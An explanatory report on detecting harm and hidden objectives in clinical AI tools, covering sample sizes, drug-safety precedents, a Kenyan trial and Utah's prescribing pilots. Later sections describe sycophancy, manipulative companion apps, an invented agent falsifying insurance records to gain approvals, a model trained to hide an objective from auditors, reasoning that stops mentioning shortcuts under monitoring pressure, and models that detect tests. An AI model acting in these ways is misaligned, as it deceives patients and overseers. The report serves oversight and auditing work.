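Because the formula squares the difference, halving the harm roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. In the earlier example of two acceptable drugs, a tool that moved drug A's share from 50% to 60% raised the complication rate from 6% to 6.2%. Detecting that increase would take about 225,000 patients in each group.

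| What staff compare | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in each group | Extra harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10% | 10.5% | 58,000 | 290 deaths |
| Complications from the two drugs | 6% | 6.2% | 225,000 | 450 complications |
| Patients prescribed drug A | 50% | 60% | 385 | Less than one complication |

### Counting recommendations instead

The last row uses the same formula. The part in brackets is larger, at 0.49, but the difference is 0.10 instead of 0.002, so 385 patients per group are enough. A large group of clinics might see that many in a few weeks.

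The tool directly affects which drug patients get, but it has a much smaller effect on the complication rate. It changes the drug to A for 10 of every 100 patients, and drug A adds two complications for every 100 patients who take it, so the tool causes 0.2 extra complications per 100 patients (10% × 2%). If good trials have already compared the drugs, staff can use the same calculation to estimate the harm before outcome data show it.

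People can detect changes in recommendations long before changes in outcomes if they know which recommendation to count. Practice Fusion saw prescribing change within five months because it was looking for that change.

A hospital that didn't know where to look could count many choices at once. If it tracked 1,000 of them and set a threshold that kept the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it would need about 1,200 patients per group for each choice, roughly three times as many as if it tracked only one. That is still far fewer than an outcome study needs. The results would be harder to interpret, because hospitals buy decision support to change decisions, so many of the differences would be real and some would be improvements. Someone with clinical knowledge would have to work out which differences were not improvements.

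### What real data add to the difficulty

The formula assumes that the two groups are alike except for the tool. But hospitals that buy a tool may treat older or sicker patients, and their death rate might be half a percentage point higher even without the tool. Collecting more data doesn't remove this confounding. With 58,000 patients in each group, the hospital would probably find a statistically significant difference and blame the tool. Analysts can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but not for unrecorded differences.

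If a vendor switches on a tool at every site on the same day, there is no comparison group, and analysts can only compare patients before and after that date. Death rates also change with the season, new treatments and the mix of patients, and any of these could hide a half-point rise or look like one. The opioid alert was easier to study because many doctors used other companies' record systems.

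Testing many outcomes makes false alarms likely. A harmless tool tested on 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each outcome, but then detecting the rise in deaths takes about 110,000 patients per group instead of 58,000.

Checking the same outcome repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of a false alarm at some point. Sequential tests set thresholds in advance that keep the total chance across all the checks at 5%. In one simple version with ten checks, each check uses a threshold of about 1%. The team can stop early if the harm is large, but detecting a half-point rise still takes many thousands of patients.

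*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that hospitals should base monitoring on formal statistical tests. It cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. But the tests it proposes are meant to detect changes in the data and declines in performance, so they target drift.

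### Vioxx and the background rate

The best-known precedent is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004 and taken by more than 80 million people. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among the older people who often take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose 74-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug.

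*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that in June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial of rofecoxib's effects on the stomach and gut. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. A fivefold difference can be detected with about 3,000 patients in each group. But the trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, and the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

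Rofecoxib's label gained a warning in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month. APPROVe was designed mainly to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel growths. So the decisive evidence came from randomised trials designed to answer other questions.

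*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale of the harm. APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which would mean about 1.3 million extra events among rofecoxib's 80 million users. This is probably much too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and in the paper's own data the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use. Even a tenth of that would be 130,000 extra events.

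Routine records contained evidence of the harm years before rofecoxib was withdrawn. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used data from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, on patients who took painkillers between 1999 and 2001. Among 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, the odds were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, the most common alternative. Naproxen did not protect the heart, so a protective effect could not explain the results of the VIGOR trial. The study appeared five months after the withdrawal.

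Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon British family doctors' records could have linked rofecoxib to heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They first compared patients who had one of these events with similar patients who had not, and found a link that was significant after three years of sales. They then compared affected patients' use of the drug just before the event with their own earlier use, and found a link that appeared after two years.

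Three years is probably the safer estimate. When a drug is new, patients are more likely to be taking it now than six months ago, so the second method can make even a harmless drug look dangerous. That may be why its estimate of the risk was almost four times normal after two years, but 1.8 times normal over the whole period. The drug had been on sale in Britain for three years by May 2002, nearly two years after the VIGOR results but more than two years before the withdrawal. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas an analyst at the time would have had to check many drugs and many harms.

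Without that knowledge, someone might have noticed only that heart attacks were rising. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reviewed data from two Boston hospitals and found that stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and celecoxib were on sale. The rate passed a warning line in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. But a team checking such a line every month for nine years would expect two or three false alarms, and crossing it would not have identified a painkiller as the cause.

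### Records that don't show the software

These studies were possible because medical records and pharmacy data show who received which drug. The same records often don't show whether software influenced a decision, so analysts cannot separate the patients it affected from the rest.

Detecting harm takes far more patients when the records show only which hospitals own a tool, and not which patients' doctors saw its advice. Suppose the tool raises the death rate from 10% to 10.5% among patients whose doctors see its advice. If doctors see the advice for half of their patients, the average rise is a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting it takes about 229,000 patients in each group. If they see it for one patient in ten, it takes about 5.7 million in each group.

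The US unique device identifier, a code that gives a device's manufacturer and model, could help. Most devices must carry one, and stand-alone software displays it on the screen. *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that hospitals and insurers generally don't put these codes in patients' records or claims. The FDA can require manufacturers to provide the codes but cannot require hospitals to record them.

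In April 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed that hospitals state whether they record the identifier of every implanted device, according to FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System*. ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency has since adopted the measure, which starts in 2027. A plan to add device identifiers to insurance claims, which the FDA had backed only for high-risk implants, stalled in 2023. Neither change would show which patients a piece of decision software had affected.

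A software identifier in every record could show that a hospital used version 3.2 of a tool, but not whether the doctor saw or followed a particular suggestion. Software that isn't legally a device doesn't need an identifier. Logs of individual recommendations, like those Noori and colleagues tested, would be more useful.

Claims data have a similar gap. Serif Health, a company that analyses insurers' prices, notes that many AI tools have no billing code of their own, so claims record only the minority of tools that insurers pay for separately.

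The missing record also affects the FDA's plans for active surveillance, in which analysts search health data for harm instead of waiting for reports. Congress required such a system for drugs in 2007 and extended the requirement to devices in 2012. By July 2024 the FDA planned to start with two types of device: the flexible tubes that doctors use to examine the small intestine, and surgical robots for removing gallbladders. Officials told GAO that they picked the robots because records and claims were more likely to show their use. Those sources would be unlikely to show the use of decision software.

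The FDA had hoped to finish the first stage by December 2024. That month, the *Active Surveillance Update* (2024) from NESTcc, the organisation building the system, still described surveillance of the two devices as a future plan. NESTcc had posted no newer update by July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* says the agency is "standing up" a programme that covers 20 million people.

Twenty million people would be enough for most of the calculations above. But without a record of whose care the software influenced, the system could not sort them into the two groups the formula requires.

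### Deciding at random who gets the tool

A hospital can avoid several of these problems by choosing at random which clinicians get a tool first. Their patients should then be similar, on average, to other clinicians' patients. Both groups experience the same seasons and new treatments, and the hospital knows who had access to the tool.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, carried out its first randomised rollout of AI Consult as part of its ordinary efforts to improve care. The tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to read the clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that half the clinicians in each clinic got the tool from late January 2025.

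*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports on the formal trial that followed, which covered 9,691 patients who visited 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, and the researchers randomly chose 52 of 103 to receive the tool. Researchers phoned the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in.

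Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering from a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. Randomising 103 clinicians balances the groups less reliably than randomising thousands of patients.

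The researchers had planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They allowed for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results, which raised the number needed by half. With the same allowance, detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would take about 470,000 patients in each group, 100 times as many as the trial had. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other. A later calculation suggested that detecting modest differences in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

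Effects on clinicians' decisions were easier to see. Doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Some of that increase may reflect better notes rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. In an unplanned analysis of all the patients, average antibiotic spending was also slightly lower with the tool, at $3.71 instead of $3.85.

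Detecting an effect on clinicians' decisions also requires enough patients. Among the 315 patients with a fever, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it, but with a group that small, only a difference of 13 percentage points or more could be reliably detected.

A trial like this could detect a bias as large as the one towards drug A if the choice between the two drugs came up in about one visit in eight. But someone would have to count the prescriptions for each drug.

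Hospitals that all plan to adopt a tool can randomise the order in which they get it. Suppose 12 hospitals do this, with one starting each month. Each month, analysts can compare the hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting. If prescribing shifts at each hospital when it starts using the tool, a seasonal change or a new guideline is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison ends when the last hospital gets the tool, unless a few clinicians continue without it. If one patient in ten sees a clinician without the tool, detecting the shift towards drug A would take about 220 patients seen without the tool and 1,950 seen with it, or somewhat more after allowing for similarities among each clinician's patients. Withholding a tool is easier to justify when nobody has shown that it improves patients' health, and the Kenyan trial did not show that AI Consult does.

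## Are generative and agentic clinical tools harder to check?

AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, gives its advice in ordinary language. A hospital can't score this advice against one recorded outcome, as it can with a sepsis alert, so several of the usual performance checks don't work. But a tester can ask the tool the same question a thousand times, which wouldn't be practical with a doctor. Agentic tools are riskier because they act on their own conclusions, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacy. A doctor may review the decision only afterwards, or not at all.

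### What changes when a tool writes its own answers

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has had headaches for two weeks. One good reply asks about her eyesight, and another tells her to see a doctor this week. A third might do both but not ask whether she is pregnant. Because several replies could be good, developers often have doctors write a checklist for each test question and count how many items a reply covers, sometimes using a second language model to do the marking. The checklist then serves as the label and has the same weakness, since a tool can get full marks even if its replies are skewed in a way the checklist doesn't cover.

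A generative tool can also give different answers to the same question. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) contrasts generative products with older models, whose results people can generally reproduce. If a chatbot sends patients with certain symptoms to an emergency department nine times out of ten, an investigator who repeats the conversation once after a complaint will probably see the safe answer. An investigator who repeats it ten times would still miss the fault about 35% of the time.

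The wording of a question can also change the answer. Suppose one patient asks whether she should stop taking her statin, and another writes that her brother feels much better since stopping his, so stopping must be fine. Even if their medical facts are identical, a model that tends to agree with people may answer them differently. A test of only neutral questions would reveal little about how the tool responds to the second patient.

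Unlike a sepsis score, a chatbot built to explain blood tests can start discussing chemotherapy. The FDA notes that this makes it harder to confirm what a device is for, and therefore to decide how risky it is.

The maker of a medical chatbot usually adapts a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may change often. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its tests before release had generally looked good. Users noticed because the change was sudden and some replies were absurd. A medical product could inherit a milder, less noticeable change even if its own maker changed nothing.

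According to the law firm Katten, the FDA's August discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device, but leaves open what to expect of a manufacturer that doesn't control the model.

### Wrong objectives a language model could pick up

Pleasing the user is the best-documented risk. In the earlier experiments on drug names, on models trained to sound warm and on patients' own beliefs, language models gave less accurate answers to medical questions, often to agree with the user. Those experiments used written questions rather than real patients, so they don't show how often this tendency changes anyone's care.

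The evidence on holding users' attention comes from outside medicine. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty. Tuning a mental-health chatbot on how long people keep chatting would reward similar tactics. For a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder, the result might be the endless reassurance described earlier. Nobody seems to have measured this in patients.

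Practice Fusion's pain alert, which favoured a sponsor, was a set of rules, but the same business model now supports generative tools. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, is free to American clinicians and earns money from advertising. An advert beside an answer doesn't show that the answer is biased, but a reader might not be able to tell if it were. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the placements and preferred the replies that contained them. They were ordinary users, though, and doctors might be more suspicious of a drug's name than consumers are of a brand name.

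An agent can also complete its task by breaking a restriction. Suppose a clinic tells an agent to get insurers to approve treatments, and the agent finds that requests for back surgery succeed when they list physiotherapy as already tried. If the developers rewarded approvals during training, the agent may learn to list physiotherapy whether or not the patient has tried it. The clinic would see a rising approval rate. Developers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. This example is invented, and the evidence for such behaviour comes from general models, including one that Google trained.

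### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's prescription pilot is an example of a government supervising an agentic clinical tool. Utah was the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. By July the state's medical board wanted it halted.

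Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can lift certain state rules for 12 months while a company tests a product. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does this for Nolla Health, whose tool issues first prescriptions as well as refills. Under the agreement, the state does not endorse the product, and Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical harm that the tool's outputs cause.

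Utah can waive only its own rules. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's tool is a medical device and whether federal law lets software prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it takes the same view of the other pilots, the agreements with Utah will have to provide most of the oversight that device law provides elsewhere.

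| Company | What the software may do | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Start and refill skin treatments for acne | First 100 patients | Every case up to the 500th patient | A sample |
| Doctronic | Renew 192 drugs | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Next 1,000 | About 10%, chosen at random |
| Legion | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |

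Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The software can then choose only from a set of preapproved treatments. It doesn't offer oral drugs or treat severe acne. These limits rule out many of the dangerous mistakes that an open-ended chatbot could make.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. In its announcement, quoted by Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, the company promises reviews at least weekly in the second stage and, in the third, reviews of a 10% sample each month plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

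### How much can a sample find?

Suppose 1% of the tool's prescriptions are wrong, and each week a physician reviews 50 chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so the physician has a 39% chance of finding at least one error. Over four weeks, that chance rises to 87%. To reach 95%, the physician would have to review 299 prescriptions.

These figures hold only if the physician recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half of them, she has only a 22% chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 50.

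Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch fairly common errors within a month or two, but a poor way to catch rare ones. The company's targets for moving between stages don't help much with rare errors. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would easily reach 95% agreement. Even 500 patients without a serious adverse event would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 170. This is not very alarming for acne creams, because serious reactions to them are rare, but the same targets would be less reassuring for blood pressure drugs.

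Doctronic's early results suggest that disagreement among reviewers is a further problem. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs* (2026), the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed them, so the second review removed about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections. If doctors differ this often, a true error rate of 1% will be hard to detect.

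Physicians thought only 69% of the referrals were necessary, which suggests the software erred on the side of caution. This is evidence against the concern that it simply gives patients what they ask for, at least while physicians check every decision.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the software, but the office judged that Doctronic's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A licensed professional still had to authorise every request at that point, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the software and its supervisors together.

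The Utah Department of Commerce sets stricter targets for Legion, requiring agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and above 99% on the next 1,000 (at most nine). The software must also pass a patient to a human if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. These rules would help catch occasional errors but wouldn't necessarily catch a systematic bias.

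### Why reviewing one prescription at a time misses a tilt

In a hypothetical case, an acne tool chooses between two equally acceptable creams, one of them a costly brand. Doctors working without the tool would choose the brand for half of the patients, but the tool chooses it for 60%. (Nothing suggests that Nolla's software does this.) A physician who reviews 50 of the prescriptions will see about 30 for the brand. She has no reason to object to any of the 50, so she records 100% agreement.

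She might notice the tilt if she counted, but one week's sample wouldn't settle it, because a tool with no tilt would choose the brand for 30 or more of 50 patients about 10% of the time. After four weeks she would have seen about 120 branded prescriptions out of 200, and a tool with no tilt would produce that many or more only about three times in 1,000. The existing reviews could expose the tilt within a month if somebody added up the choices and knew what doctors would have prescribed. But reviewers judge whether a prescription is acceptable, so their reviews don't show what they would have prescribed themselves.

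A renewal tool could have a bias that is even harder to see. Doctronic's software is allowed to renew a drug or refer the patient, but not to change the treatment. Doctors sometimes respond to a renewal request by stopping a drug that the patient no longer needs. If the software rarely refers such patients, they will stay on their drugs for longer. Each renewal is easy to defend because a doctor originally chose the drug and the patient asked for the renewal.

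The companies' reports to the state may not help. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Legion must also report how many renewals it accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm. Neither list includes the share of patients who receive each product, though the companies could easily supply it.

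Nolla's agreement does restrict hidden sponsorship. The company may advertise a product to its Utah users only if it labels the advert clearly and discloses any deal to promote or recommend the product. Under such a rule, Practice Fusion would have had to tell doctors about Purdue's money or break its contract. But neither this rule nor the federal label for predictive tools can reveal a preference that nobody at the company knows about.

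### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors can examine the model itself instead of waiting for a pattern to show up in prescriptions. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how well this works in a game where one team hid an objective in a language model and four others tried to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the game's design.

Marks and colleagues trained their language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting quirks in reward models, whether or not this helped the user. Developers use a reward model to predict how highly people will rate an answer, then tune the language model to score well on it. One invented quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the language model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal what it was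 doing.

The auditors didn't know the objective, but three of the four teams found it. Those three could question the model, study its internal workings and search samples of its training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts.

Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, whereas a hospital has no particular reason to suspect that its chatbot has a hidden objective. The task was harder than most clinical cases would be in one respect, because somebody had deliberately trained the model to keep its objective secret.

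Later results are mixed on how much auditors can find without inside access to a model. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which sending prompts was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* itself covers models with many different hidden behaviours, all trained to resist direct questions. In its tests, an automated auditor did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies, so outside auditors may still be able to find hidden behaviours.

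Access to the model is likely to be the main obstacle in medicine. A hospital can usually only send prompts to its chatbot. The company that sold the chatbot may be in a similar position if it rents the foundation model from another developer. The FDA points out that even that developer may not know everything in its training data, because the datasets are so large. The developer could still run the most thorough audit, but it is furthest from the patients and may not know that anyone is using its model to choose drugs.

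### Can a tool's own explanation be trusted?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. A hospital might hope to do the same. If a model wrote that it was choosing a cream because the manufacturer sponsors the app, a reviewer could detect the bias from that sentence alone.

A training run at Google suggests how this protection can fail. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A model can respond to such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts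 that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the solutions' features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Both figures come from one small run that was not part of any released model, and the tasks were not clinical. The exact numbers may differ elsewhere, but the same effect could occur wherever developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks.

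Medical companies have an innocent reason to do that. Suppose physicians rate a tool's explanations and mark it down for mentioning the price of a drug or the patient's evident wish for an antibiotic. If the developers tune the model on these ratings, the explanations will improve, but the prescriptions may stay the same, and a reviewer will find the stated reasons easier to accept.

An explanation is therefore more useful for detecting a shortcut than for ruling one out. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so anyone reading its reasoning would have found many of them. But a reader who found none in a particular case couldn't conclude that the model hadn't taken one.

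This further weakens the safeguard in US law that exempts software from device rules only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Clinicians can review a dosing formula itself, but with a language model they review text the model has written about its recommendation, and they cannot directly check that the text describes what produced the answer.

### What testers can do with software but not with doctors

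Human prescribers also have biases they don't mention. A doctor who has had lunch with a sales representative may prescribe more of the representative's drug and sincerely believe she chose it on the evidence. Nobody keeps a full record of what she considered, and she can't see the same patient again without remembering the first visit. A generative tool has some large advantages over her in these respects.

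First, people can experiment on the tool. A tester could write 10,000 simulated acne patients, run them all through the tool in a day and count how often it chose each cream. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift in one cream's share from 50% to about 51.4%, without exposing any real patient to the shift. The tester could also change one detail at a time, such as the patient's income or whether she asks for a product by name, and see whether the choice changes. The effect of a single detail is very hard to isolate in real patients, who differ in many ways at once.

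Utah already has some of what this requires. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must give the state a demonstration or a test version of the product, which officials can try to break. If the product includes generative AI, applicants must also hand over the cases they used in their own adversarial tests. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. The company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the tool's recommendations in real cases. Measuring agreement misses the same problems before launch as afterwards, but the company could already count the choices the tool made in those 10,000 cases.

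Software can also record everything it does. ICT&Health reports that Doctronic logs every decision and reports it to the state. With a complete log, an analyst doesn't have to rely on a sample of 50 and can recheck old cases when they suspect a new problem. Nolla's agreement allows state-vetted outside auditors to receive patient-level data with identifying details removed, which is better access than researchers had in most of the documented cases.

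These advantages apply most clearly to biases that someone has already thought of. A tester who suspects the tool favors sponsors will count the branded products it recommends, and one who suspects it flatters patients will vary what the simulated patient wants. Neither would discover that the tool refers too few people with darker skin unless the simulated patients included them and the tester compared the groups. The tester also needs a rough idea of the right proportion, which can't be learned from simulating 10,000 patients.

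Scale also makes AI compare less favourably with doctors. One doctor's habits affect her own patients, and other doctors' habits may partly cancel them out. When a single model prescribes for a whole state, every patient is exposed to the same tendency. But once someone finds the problem, the company can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would take years.

Some models can apparently tell when they are being tested, which makes them harder to check. *AuditBench* lists this among the behaviours that researchers have built into models for study, along with deliberate underperformance on tests. An invented patient's messages may be tidier than a real one's, with no spelling mistakes and every symptom in order, and a model could learn to be more careful with such cases. Testers can reduce this risk by replaying real conversations from the log with the names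 removed and one detail changed.

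## Which checks would find a wrong objective, and what would they cost?

No single check would have exposed every wrong objective documented so far. The table applies seven checks to three real tools and to an invented one that has learned, without anyone intending it, to favour one of two acceptable drugs. The entries are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Check | Cost-based risk score | Epic's first sepsis model | Opioid alert | Unintended tilt towards drug A |
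|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of label, funding and intended effect | Yes, if a buyer questioned the label | Partly | Only if the vendor was honest | No |
| Audit of the label | Yes | Yes | No, it had no label | Probably not |
| Paired simulated patients | Only if the pairs differed in past spending | Yes, if the pairs differed in doctors' orders | No | Only if the tilt varies with a detail the pairs change |
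| Comparison with guidelines | No | No | Yes | No, the guidelines allow both drugs |
| Review of sponsored content | No | No | Yes | No |
| Protected reports by staff | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if an employee came forward | Unlikely |
| Data for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late | Yes, if someone suspected it |

### Checking what the developers chose

Disclosure is probably the cheapest check. The developer states on a form which outcome the model learned to predict and who paid for the tool. The form should also have a separate line for how the tool is meant to change care. If asked how it expected prescribing to change, Practice Fusion would have had to reveal its sales forecast or lie. If an honest developer states that it expects no change in the choice between two drugs, hospitals can compare that statement with later prescribing.

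US certification rules will soon stop requiring labels with some of this information. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label. Even basic facts are often missing for devices the FDA has reviewed. In a study of 903 authorised AI devices that Price cites, fewer than a third had results reported separately for men and women, and under a quarter had results reported by age.

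A disclosure helps only if the reader sees the problem. The actuaries who evaluated the cost-based score used the same label themselves.

A label audit checks the model's scores against a separate measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The auditors need the scores and the patients' records, but not the model's code.

Chart review can take little work. Suppose auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one chronic condition between two groups with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of that size at the programme's threshold. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of three, the auditors need about 140 patients in each group. At half an hour per chart, a nurse could review all 280 charts in three and a half weeks. A small hospital might have more trouble finding enough patients with similar scores.

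Hospitals can also share the results of a label audit more easily than those of a drift check. Drift depends on local patients and practice, so each hospital has to keep looking for it. A bad label is part of the design, so a few hospitals can audit for it and warn every other customer.

Price cites a 2017 estimate that it cost $90,000 to validate a kidney model at a new site and build it into the local workflow. If each of the 170 customers using Epic's sepsis model by 2021 had spent that much, the total would have been $15.3 million. Five shared audits at the same price would have cost $450,000, or about $2,650 per customer. These figures are rough because the estimate is old and includes work that an audit would not need. Five sites might also be too few for a label such as a billing code, which hospitals use differently.

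Sponsored content needs a different kind of review, because a simple rule-based alert has no training label to check. Independent clinicians can read the text, the trigger rules and the contract before release, and compare them with accepted guidelines. The opioid settlement required this of Practice Fusion. The method suits content written in advance. With a chatbot that generates its replies live, reviewers could approve the advertising rules but only sample the answers. Reviewers would also see only content the vendor discloses as sponsored, and a vendor that pays them has some power over them.

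### Checking what the tool recommends

Testers can write two simulated patients who differ in one fact that should not matter, such as their insurer, and run both through the tool. Economists have long tested employers for discrimination in the same way, using pairs of near-identical CVs.

Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs in which one patient has public insurance and the other private. In 40 pairs, the tool refers only one patient to a specialist, and in 30 of those it refers the privately insured one. A generative tool can give different answers to identical patients, so the 40 differing pairs are not alarming in themselves, but random differences should favour each type of patient about equally. If insurance made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about two times in 1,000.

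Testers need only a way to submit invented patients, so this is one of the few checks an outsider can run without the vendor's help. The tests of the UK's liver score through its online calculator and the experiments on patients' beliefs were both done this way.

Choosing the right fact to change is harder. Pairs that differed only in race would have received identical cost-based scores, because the model did not use race. Testers would have needed two equally ill patients, one of whom had seen a doctor less often. A fact can also matter for a good reason. A drug that a patient's insurer won't cover may be a poor choice for her, so clinicians should decide before the test which differences they would accept.

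Testing with paired patients can't detect a preference that applies to everyone, because a tool that always favours drug A will suggest it to both members of a pair. Testers could check for a sponsor's influence only if the vendor let them run the same patients with the sponsorship switched on and off.

Someone with a log of real recommendations can instead count them and compare the totals with guidelines. For the opioid alert, this would have shown that the tool offered extended-release drugs to patients who had never taken opioids. The log must contain enough clinical detail to show which guideline applies to each patient. Clinicians must also turn each guideline into rules a computer can check, though hospitals could share that work.

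If a guideline allows several treatments, analysts also need a comparison with clinicians who don't use the tool. A mismatch with the guideline doesn't prove that the tool is wrong, because the guideline may be out of date.

### Letting more people look

Employees sometimes know about a wrong objective long before anyone else, as some did at Practice Fusion.

The US False Claims Act protects employees from retaliation when they report fraud against federal programmes, and can give them a share of the money the government recovers. This suits a case of kickbacks, but an engineer who thinks her employer has picked a poor label may have no fraud to report. She would need protection for raising a safety concern in good faith, and someone outside the company with the expertise to assess it. Even with both, a wrong objective would go unreported if no employee had noticed it.

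Outside researchers found the problems with the cost-based score and Epic's first sepsis model. They can find a problem even if no one at the company has noticed it. Their main obstacles are privacy and data owners' reluctance to share.

Price has argued for methods such as federated learning, in which hospitals keep their patient records and share only what a model learns from them. A label audit could work similarly. Each hospital would run the same program on its own records and send back a short table showing each group's average number of illnesses at each score. However, averages for very small groups can identify people, so hospitals may have to leave them out. The omitted groups could include those for whom the label works worst, such as patients in remote areas.

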